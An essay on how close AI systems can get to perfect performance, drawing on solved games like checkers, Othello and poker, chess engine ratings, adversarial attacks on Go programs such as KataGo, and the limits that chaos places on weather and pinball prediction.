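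The forward search looked at roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of the possible positions. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as grandmasters had suspected for decades. So, as in noughts and crosses, even a superintelligent system could do no better than draw against the finished program from the starting position.

Even so, the program might miss a win. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that if one side makes a losing mistake, their proof does not necessarily show how to exploit it, because proving a draw does not require that information.

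The same gap appears in Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claims a weak solution, again a draw. He chose 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose values together would settle the game. To find those values, he used Edax, an existing Othello program, to solve each of about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Edax's count of the positions it searched came to 1.5 × 10¹⁸.

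Computational Complexity (2023), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified Takizawa's work. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a thread that ernest (2023) started on a computer chess forum, one contributor worried that Takizawa's change to Edax might make it overlook moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, then read the altered code and approved it. He was also fairly sure that his solver was correct, because he had tested it on thousands of positions. Delorme's review answers the worry about the change, but it doesn't repeat the calculation. Takizawa has published his code and data so that others can do that.

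He also concedes that his solution is only "just above the criteria". The program still needs a lot of computation to choose its move in some positions, and it may fail to punish a blunder. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, therefore proposes a standard between weak and strong. A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise when at least one player plays perfectly. He reached this standard for 6 × 6 Othello. When he tried to list all the positions that a strong solution of the same game would need, he ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

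### Poker and the worst possible opponent

In poker the players cannot see each other's cards, so no strategy wins every hand, and the best result has to be an average. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent.

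If $v$ is that value and $u(\sigma, \tau)$ is what strategy $\sigma$ wins on average against strategy $\tau$, the exploitability of $\sigma$ is

$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

A player's exploitability is how far their average result falls below the game's value when the opponent knows their strategy and picks the most damaging reply. If the score is the average result a player can guarantee, exploitability is exactly the player's room for improvement.

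*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper, describes how a program called Cepheus brought exploitability almost to zero in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Cepheus improved by playing against itself. After each round, it calculated how much better each alternative action would have done and shifted toward the better ones. This took 900 processor-years over 68.5 days. The final exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind, the basic unit of the stakes, per hand. With a big blind of $10, an opponent using the best possible counter-strategy would gain about one cent a hand.

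The team had a reason for stopping there. Imagine somebody who plays the most damaging strategy without error, 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. Luck makes the result of a single hand vary with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so for the exploitation to show up at the usual 95% level of confidence, it would have to exceed

$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per hand}$$

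Cepheus is just below this threshold. Someone who played perfectly against it for a lifetime could not reliably distinguish it from an exact solution, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved".

Researchers could also use the nearly perfect player to re-examine earlier programs, which had seemed to be converging on optimal play because each one beat its predecessors by a small margin. All figures in the table are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

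| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris (2008) | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean (2009) | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean (2011) | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, but an ideal opponent could have won more than 200 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it, over four times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than Polaris did, but was almost twice as exploitable. So a program can do better in matches while being further from perfect play. Programs that play Go far better than any human also have weaknesses that people can exploit.

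A perfect player can still lose money in this game. The dealer has an advantage of about 89 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the other player should expect to lose that much however well they play. An equilibrium strategy also isn't the best way to win money from weak players. When members of the public played Cepheus online, even the top fifth of those with enough games to judge lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program that studied their habits could presumably have won more, but it would have had to depart from equilibrium and become easier to exploit. The best achievable result depends on the opponent, so a description of the task has to include the opponent.

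### Chess and the Elo scale

Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Nobody has proved what result perfect play leads to, though most experts believe it is a draw. Takizawa suggests that chess may be the next major game to be solved, but expects that this might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. In Othello, the program Edax searched about one in every seven billion positions. Searching the same fraction of chess positions would mean searching 5 × 10¹⁶ times as many.

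Since they cannot measure headroom in chess directly, players and programmers measure strength by results. The standard method is the Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

When A is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A should score ten points for every one that B scores, which is what people mean by calling a 400-point lead odds of 10 to 1. A could get that score with 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or with 82 wins and 18 draws. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding a thousand points to everyone's rating would change no prediction.

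The chess rating scale has no maximum, although there must be an upper limit to how well chess can be played. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, has used chess to argue that intelligence also has an upper limit.

### Engines after Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov was rated 2795, and a score of 58% corresponds to an advantage of 58 rating points, which would put Deep Blue at about 2850, though six games leave a very wide margin of error. Deep Blue was a specially built machine that examined some 200 million positions a second. Twelve years later the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10. Much of the progress in between came from getting more out of each position examined.

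Chess engines have kept improving since they overtook humans. In late 2017 AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, beat a version of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was 150 points stronger than the version that lost, according to its developers. In their tests, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15. Versions 17, 18 and 19 gained up to 46, 46 and 44 points respectively, each over the version before, and version 19 was out by September 2026.

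These gains add up to 336 points, or odds of about 7 to 1, not counting versions 12 to 15, which introduced neural networks. The sum probably overstates the improvement, because an engine often gains more against its own earlier versions than against other programs. Still, nearly all of the improvement came two decades or more after Deep Blue. Some of it is in speed, and the developers estimated that moving from version 14 to version 17 would let someone analyse games at least six times as fast at roughly the same quality.

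Rating lists support the same conclusion but need careful reading. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 3829 for another variant with altered starting positions. These ratings differ by 264 points because each list has its own zero point. A program's rating can also change without any change to the program. CCRL (2025), the volunteer group that runs these lists, rated Torch v4 at 4090 for Fischer Random in December 2025, and nine months later the same version was rated 4081.

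It would therefore be a mistake to subtract Magnus Carlsen's 2882, the highest human rating ever, from either of these numbers. Differences within a list are more reliable. On the Fischer Random list for September 2026, the top engine, Reckless, is rated 433 points above the 55th, which corresponds to odds of 12 to 1. The 55th engine would beat any human. So there was room for a tenfold advantage over a program that was already superhuman, and nobody could have seen this from human-level play.

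### How draws compress the scale

Strong chess engines mostly draw with one another. In a January 2026 test reported in Schröder's *Diary STC rating list*, the latest Stockfish played 27,000 games against other engines, winning 33%, drawing 62% and losing 5%. It won more than six games for each one it lost, but because of the draws its score was 64%, which amounts to an advantage of only 100 Elo points.

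Suppose that chess is a draw and that a perfect player meets an engine that makes a losing mistake in a fraction $w$ of its games. Suppose also that the perfect player wins all of those and draws the rest. Its score is $(1+w)/2$, and its Elo advantage is

$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{1+w}{1-w}$$

An engine that makes a losing mistake in half its games is rated 191 points below the perfect player. The gap is 35 points if it makes one in every ten games, and 3.5 points if it makes one in every hundred. Reducing losing mistakes from one game in ten to one in a hundred therefore makes an engine ten times as reliable but raises its rating by only about 31 points, so someone who looked only at ratings might conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Ord raises a similar problem about the choice of scale in AI forecasts.

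Engine testers avoid some of the compression by starting games from openings that favour one side. Each pair of engines plays the same opening twice, with colours reversed, and the testers count which engine did better over the two games. This is one reason Stockfish still gains over 40 points with each release, so the size of the gain partly depends on the choice of openings.

Game pairs also prove that engines are imperfect. A perfect player would get at least the correct result of the opening with each colour, so it could never lose a pair. Against version 18, Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses. But it does lose some, so it makes mistakes that an older version of the same program can exploit.

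### What exact answers reveal about engines

In chess positions with few pieces, mistakes can be identified directly using endgame tablebases, which programmers compute backward in the same way as the checkers database. Tablebases now cover all of the more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, and have been used to disprove some confident human opinions. For over a century, experts thought that two bishops could not generally beat a lone knight. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, showed that they usually can, although it may take 66 moves. In one seven-piece position, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, and nobody has been able to explain the purpose of most of them.

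In 2021 Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller used tablebases to check the moves of Leela Chess Zero, a strong neural-network engine, in endings with at most five pieces. It made mistakes even there, though fewer when it searched for longer. In practice engines can avoid such errors by looking up the answer in a tablebase. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) presents a weak solution of chess on a 5 × 5 board, showing that the game is a draw with perfect play. It also identifies positions in which an adapted version of Stockfish misjudged who was better.

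None of this shows how often engines make mistakes with thirty pieces on the board. One way to estimate how far they are from perfect play is to plot players' ratings against their average error per move and extend the line to zero error. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who rates players by the quality of their moves, did this with human games and estimated that perfect play would be rated in the mid-3000s. Today's engines have higher ratings than that, but their ratings are not on the human scale, so they don't show that the estimate was wrong. The method also relies on an engine to identify errors, so it misses mistakes that the engine would make itself. Perfect play may be 50 points above the best engines or several hundred, and I know of no argument that settles which.

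### Starting without a piece

If an engine wins every game against humans, the Elo formula cannot measure how much stronger it is. Handicap games provide some of that information. In January 2016 Komodo, then one of the strongest engines, played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a different advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. Nakamura drew three and lost the fourth. A knight, however, was too large a handicap. In 2020 Komodo started every game against the grandmaster David Smerdon a knight down and lost the match 5–1.

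Leela's developers later trained versions of their engine specifically to play with a piece missing from the start. On the website Lichess, these versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. The same grandmasters would have lost ordinary games to both Komodo and Leela, so the results would have shown no difference between the two engines.

But being good at odds games is different from playing close to perfectly. A player who is a knight down should lose to a perfect opponent whatever they do, so a strong solution, such as a tablebase covering the whole game, would rate nearly all their moves as equally bad. Leela wins because it keeps the position complicated, and people make mistakes in complicated positions. The best achievable result in these games depends on the mistakes humans make as well as on the rules of chess, and nobody has computed it.

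### Which other tasks resemble games

Chinook, Cepheus and Stockfish all play games with complete rules and a fixed goal. Because the rules are complete, a program can work out the consequences of a move without trying it in the world. Practice therefore takes only computing time, and Stockfish's developers trained its latest network on hundreds of billions of positions. The goal is also clear, since checkmate means the same thing in every chess game.

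Few tasks outside such games have closed rules, a clear goal and results that can be checked quickly. Formal mathematics has closed rules, and a computer can check a proof quickly, but no rule determines which theorems are worth proving. Someone developing a drug may have a clear goal, but each trial takes years and nobody knows all the rules by which the body works. In a negotiation, the parties may change their minds about what they want halfway through.

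A superintelligent system might get round some of this by practising in simulations it builds. That would make practice easier, but the system would be learning the rules of the simulation. A physicist in 1894 with unlimited simulated planets would have become extremely good at Newtonian orbits, but every simulation would have left out the extra 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit precesses.

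## Go: superhuman programs with exploitable weaknesses

Like chess, Go has complete rules and a clear goal, and programs can easily play many practice games. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. A connected group of stones stays on the board while at least one point next to it is empty, and an opponent who fills the last such point removes the whole group. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far more than chess, so nobody is close to solving it. Programs play much better than any human in ordinary games, yet people have beaten them with a strategy that fails against human amateurs.

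### From AlphaGo to KataGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in May 2017. Both versions had first learned to imitate human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

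On DeepMind's Elo scale, the 2016 version of AlphaGo is rated 3739, the 2017 version 4858, and a longer-trained AlphaGo Zero 5185. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over the 2017 version corresponds to an expected score of 87%, and it won 89 of their 100 games.

DeepMind never released these programs. The strongest Go program that anybody can download is KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019. It soon beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

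AlphaGo Zero and KataGo both combine a neural network with a search. For any position $s$, the network gives a probability $P(s,a)$ to each possible next move $a$ and estimates who will win. The search then explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result the search has found after that move, $N(s)$ is how often the search has passed through the position, $N(s,a)$ is how often it has tried the move, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When its time is up, the program usually plays the move it has tried most.

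Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's choices and its estimates match the final results. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples for the next network.

The formula also shows how a program can miss a strong move. In the one game that Lee won, AlphaGo's network had given his decisive move a probability of about one in ten thousand. With $c = 1$, after 10,000 passes through a position, the second term for an untried move with that probability is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. The search will probably not try the move unless every other move looks bad.

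### An attacker that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program used the same kind of network and search as KataGo, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. The program began with random play against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version or one that searched more.

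The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass, which can end the game, while KataGo was behind on points under the rules used for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and it found a more serious weakness. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which they estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version and 95.7% against the repaired one. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

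The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has time to save the ring but usually doesn't, because its network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. No set of Elo ratings can fit all these results. A score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points above it, but KataGo is rated far above the amateurs who beat the attacker.

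Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the plan by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat virtually anyone. Others have since used the plan against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt.

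### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which an opponent was carrying out the ring attack. By May 2023, KataGo was almost immune to the original attacker. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against that version of KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was this same training, which the developers had continued and extended. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that KataGo's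 usual network might judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
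| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separate attacker's win rate against the nine-round version fell to 4% when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. But every defended program still had weaknesses, and finding them usually took a fraction of the computing power that had gone into the program.

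In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and plays as if it could capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and the attacker brings a dead group back to life. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

The nine-round version beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so it had learned something about rings. To a human, the new rings are hardly different from the old ones and no harder to defend against. The network seems to have learned each variation more or less separately. The vision transformer result also counts against Wu's explanation, since a different kind of network had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side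 would create.

They still think a full repair may be possible. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences, so a faster way to find attacks would let KataGo train against many more of them.

In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released their own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says these networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a new attacker against them. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, an interview from August 2026, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that the obvious versions of the ring attack no longer work. He believes that many other weaknesses exist, though most may be much harder for people to understand. That is one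 expert's opinion, but it fits what happened after each earlier repair.

### Errors that weaker players can predict

KataGo fails the test of relative efficiency, which requires that an observer cannot systematically predict a system's errors. If KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99% while a ring is forming, someone who knows the plan can tell that the estimate is far too high. If KataGo wins only 3% of such games, the expected error is 0.03 − 0.99 = −0.96, nearly as large as it could be. That person can also name a better move, which is to defend the ring. An amateur who thinks KataGo has blundered by not defending it would be right, though an amateur should ordinarily assume that a superhuman program has a good reason for its move.

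The headroom this leaves depends on how the program is scored. In a game without draws, a perfect player who takes each colour half the time can guarantee a score of 50% against any opponent. When the 2022 version of KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, it could guarantee no more than about 3%, so its headroom was at least 47 points out of 50. Against ordinary human opponents, it won practically every game and had almost no headroom. The headroom of the poker program Hyperborean 2009 also depended on the scoring method, but the difference was smaller.

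One reply is that the weakness was very hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before. Finding it took a copy of the network and more than 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor. KataGo may have been efficient relative to every human on this point until a few people got a new tool. No human has faced such a test, since nobody can play millions of games against a person who never changes. Morse thinks anyone who searched hard for mistakes in a human player would find them too.

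I think this reply is fair as a comparison with humans, but it does little to defend near-perfection. Finding the plan took a lot of effort, but it only had to be found once. After that, people could learn it from game records and use it against programs whose networks they had never seen.

Ring positions almost never come up in normal play, so they did little harm to people who used KataGo to analyse ordinary games. But an opponent who wants a ring can create one in game after game.

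The most important reply is that a more general system might notice the problem and correct it. KataGo's network doesn't change while it plays, so it can lose a thousand games in the same way. A person who lost one game to the ring would start counting the empty points next to it. A superintelligent system could presumably do that too, and might look through its own losses for other patterns. The results so far give some reason to doubt this, because neither more search nor training on examples fully removed the weakness. But KataGo can't reason about why it lost, so these results don't show what a system with that ability would do. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* suggests defences that update a program while its opponents are still looking for an exploit.

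### Two stones against the best human

Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, but handicap games give a rough idea of how far players are from it. In these games, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones. Professionals used to guess that the best of them would need about three stones against a perfect player.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a handicap of two stones, worth about 18 points. Some analysts had suggested that six stones might be necessary, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin lost the first game but won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. In the third, he started about 18.5 points ahead and gave up only 7 over roughly 110 moves of his own, or about 0.06 points per move. He did not use the ring attack. In the second game he followed a standard opening sequence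 of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications.

The conditions favoured Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo also played without the mode that makes it more aggressive in handicap games. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90% of casual games against professionals with the same handicap.

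Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, mainly because the winning margins are tiny when top programs play each other or KataGo plays itself. If he is right and Shin needs about two stones against KataGo, the old guess of three stones was a good one.

Narrow margins between similar programs can be misleading, however, as they were for the early poker programs. When KataGo plays itself, neither side is likely to exploit a mistake that both make. For the first few years, mishandling the ring was one of those mistakes.

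## Weather and pinball: limits on prediction

In Go, a better player can hope for a better result until play is perfect. On some tasks, such as calling a fair coin, even the best possible result is poor. Unlike the coin, the weather and a bouncing pinball can be predicted for a while by a good forecaster, but after that nobody can predict them. How much longer a more intelligent forecaster could predict them depends mainly on how fast small errors grow.

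### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes, a property known as sensitive dependence on initial conditions. At first the gap between the two grows exponentially. An initial error $\delta_0$ becomes about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after a time $t$, where $\lambda$ is the growth rate. If $\Delta$ is the largest error that a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until

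$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

This time $T$ is the prediction horizon. The initial error appears inside a logarithm, so the horizon grows slowly as measurement improves. If errors double every day, instruments twice as accurate extend the horizon by one day, and instruments a thousand times as accurate extend it by about ten. AI Impacts notes that weather forecasts seem to have improved linearly over time, and guesses that this is because forecasters have used exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder.

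How fast errors grow makes a bigger difference. Planetary orbits are also chaotic, but errors in predicting them take about five million years to grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), so astronomers can calculate the dates of eclipses centuries ahead.

### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts worked out the horizon for a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces between three round disks at the corners of a triangle. The disks have a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least $L$ = 5 cm wide. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball never loses speed. The player tries to keep it between the disks for as many bounces as possible.

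Suppose the ball is off its intended path by a small distance $db$. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a spot where the surface faces a slightly different way. If the ball strikes at an angle $\theta$ to the surface's perpendicular, the direction of the surface changes by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$, and the direction of the rebound changes by twice that. When the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown to at least

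$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db = 5\,db$$

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) into one of at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the middle of one could miss it.

If a prediction can be off by up to 2 cm, a player who places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for 3.3 bounces. Placing it a thousand times more precisely extends this to 7.6 bounces. A further thousandfold improvement, which reduces the placement error to the size of an atom, extends it to 11.9. AI Impacts grants that a superintelligence might predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than people can, if it designed sharper cameras or smoother disks.

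AI Impacts also argues that nobody could ever predict more than twelve bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from determining the ball's position more finely than an atom's width without making its velocity less certain. This limit is too strict for such a heavy object. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the principle would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would make about 22 bounces predictable. The constant jostling of atoms in the ball and disks would probably impose a limit sooner. The correction hardly weakens the argument, though, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

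### The two-week limit

The usual estimate of the limit on weather prediction is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, a rate at which an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

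Lorenz added a more discouraging argument in 1969. According to the horizon formula, a forecaster who keeps reducing the initial error can extend the horizon as far as they like, although slowly. Lorenz argued that this might fail in the atmosphere, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about one cloud soon becomes a mistake about a thunderstorm, and later about a whole weather system. Suppose an error takes a time $\tau$ to spread from features half the size of a weather system to the system itself, and that each further halving of size shortens the time by a factor $r$. Even an error that starts in infinitely small features then needs only

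$$\tau + r\tau + r^2\tau + \dots = \frac{\tau}{1-r}$$

to reach the top. For idealised turbulence $r$ is about 0.63, so the total is 2.7$\tau$. Measuring ever smaller features buys less and less extra time, and no amount of measurement gets past the total. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary exponential growth.

Later estimates have moved the limit only modestly. Vonich and Hakim cite Zhang and colleagues, who found in 2019 that reducing initial errors to a tenth of today's would give useful forecasts out to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. In other experiments, researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost the same state. The two runs became no more alike than unrelated weather after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many runs, which cancels some of the random error, extends forecasting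 skill to about 23 days.

### Models that learn from past weather

All of those estimates come from physical models, which calculate the weather from equations for air, heat and water. A learned weather model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state some hours later, and forecasters run it repeatedly to look further ahead. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such models now beat the best physical ones on a wide range of common measures, while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. The learned models are less reliable on extreme events unlike anything in their training data, and they reproduce small-scale weather poorly.

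Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone. By one estimate, doing so would require 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster who finds the most similar past day and predicts that the same weather will follow. Neural networks learn more general rules and can apply what happened in one region to another. The estimate applied only to the matching method, though people could easily have mistaken it for a limit on all forecasting from past data.

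Learned models have not broken the two-week limit. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, with its usual 24-hour step, gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, meaning that for that long its predicted departures from the seasonal average have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones.

### Forecasts corrected with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested whether the two-week limit is correct using GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind. They made forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, changed the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, and these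 forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

None of these runs was a real forecast, because the method requires the outcome as an input. Someone who has seen where a pinball ended up can search for a launch that would send it there, but that doesn't mean they could have aimed it there beforehand. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, and claim only that starting states exist from which a model can follow the real weather for a month. They read the classical theory as implying that no such states should exist, so they infer that the atmosphere's large-scale motion is probably predictable at least a month ahead.

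The inference depends on what the changes corrected. If they removed measurement errors, they should help any good model, so Vonich and Hakim gave the changed starting states to Pangu-Weather. At four days its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Much of the correction evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The test was a little unfair, since Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two points in time in GraphCast's starting state and works on a finer grid.

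Some evidence suggests that the changes also fixed real errors. On average, they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements suggest that the standard reconstruction of past weather makes part of this circulation too weak. But adding the average change to every starting state reduced error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the benefit came from changes specific to each day.

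Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a more general reason for caution about using these models to measure the limit, which is that the models lack the butterfly effect. Tiny errors grow in them, but without the early burst that physical models show. To find out why, the researchers trained twelve networks on a small artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced something like the butterfly effect. Those trained on only the slow variables, at longer intervals, did not, and errors in them grew about eight times too slowly, yet they forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately.

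The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. Shortening the step from 24 hours to one hour brought back something like the butterfly effect and cut the useful range from 9.3 days to 2.0. The researchers also trained networks to run backward, and these could reconstruct the weather of 6.5 days earlier. This should be practically impossible, because reversing friction and mixing makes tiny errors grow very quickly.

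So leaving out the fast, small-scale motions can improve a network's forecasts but also make it a poor guide to the limit. According to the horizon formula, a growth rate eight times too small gives a horizon eight times too long. The question is still open, and Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may hardly affect the large scales, in which case the networks lose little by leaving out the small-scale motions. In support of their view, their runs matched the real atmosphere, while the older estimates mostly compare a model with itself.

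Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, a month-long forecast would need an extremely precise starting state. When they ran GraphCast from slightly different states, the difference doubled about once a day after the third day. At that rate, an error grows more than 100 million times larger between day 3 and day 30. No network of weather stations and satellites measures the air to eight digits. A superintelligent system might infer a better starting state from the same observations, but it could hardly infer one that precise.

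### What the argument from chaos shows

In their AI Impacts article on omniscience, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that even a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, constrained only by physics, could not predict chaotic systems in detail. Chaos would magnify its measurement errors until the predictions failed. They are arguing against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and could therefore calculate the whole future. They conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns wherever success depends on detailed predictions of chaotic systems.

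Chaotic systems can still be predictable in some respects. Anyone with old records can work out how often it rains in Paris in spring, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next spring. A superintelligent system might find statistical patterns that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems, even the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

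This argument rules out omniscience, but it doesn't count against near-perfection. If nobody can forecast the weather sixty days ahead better than historical averages do, a printed table of those averages is near-perfect at that task. A superintelligent system couldn't improve on the table, although it might forecast next week's weather much better than anyone does today.

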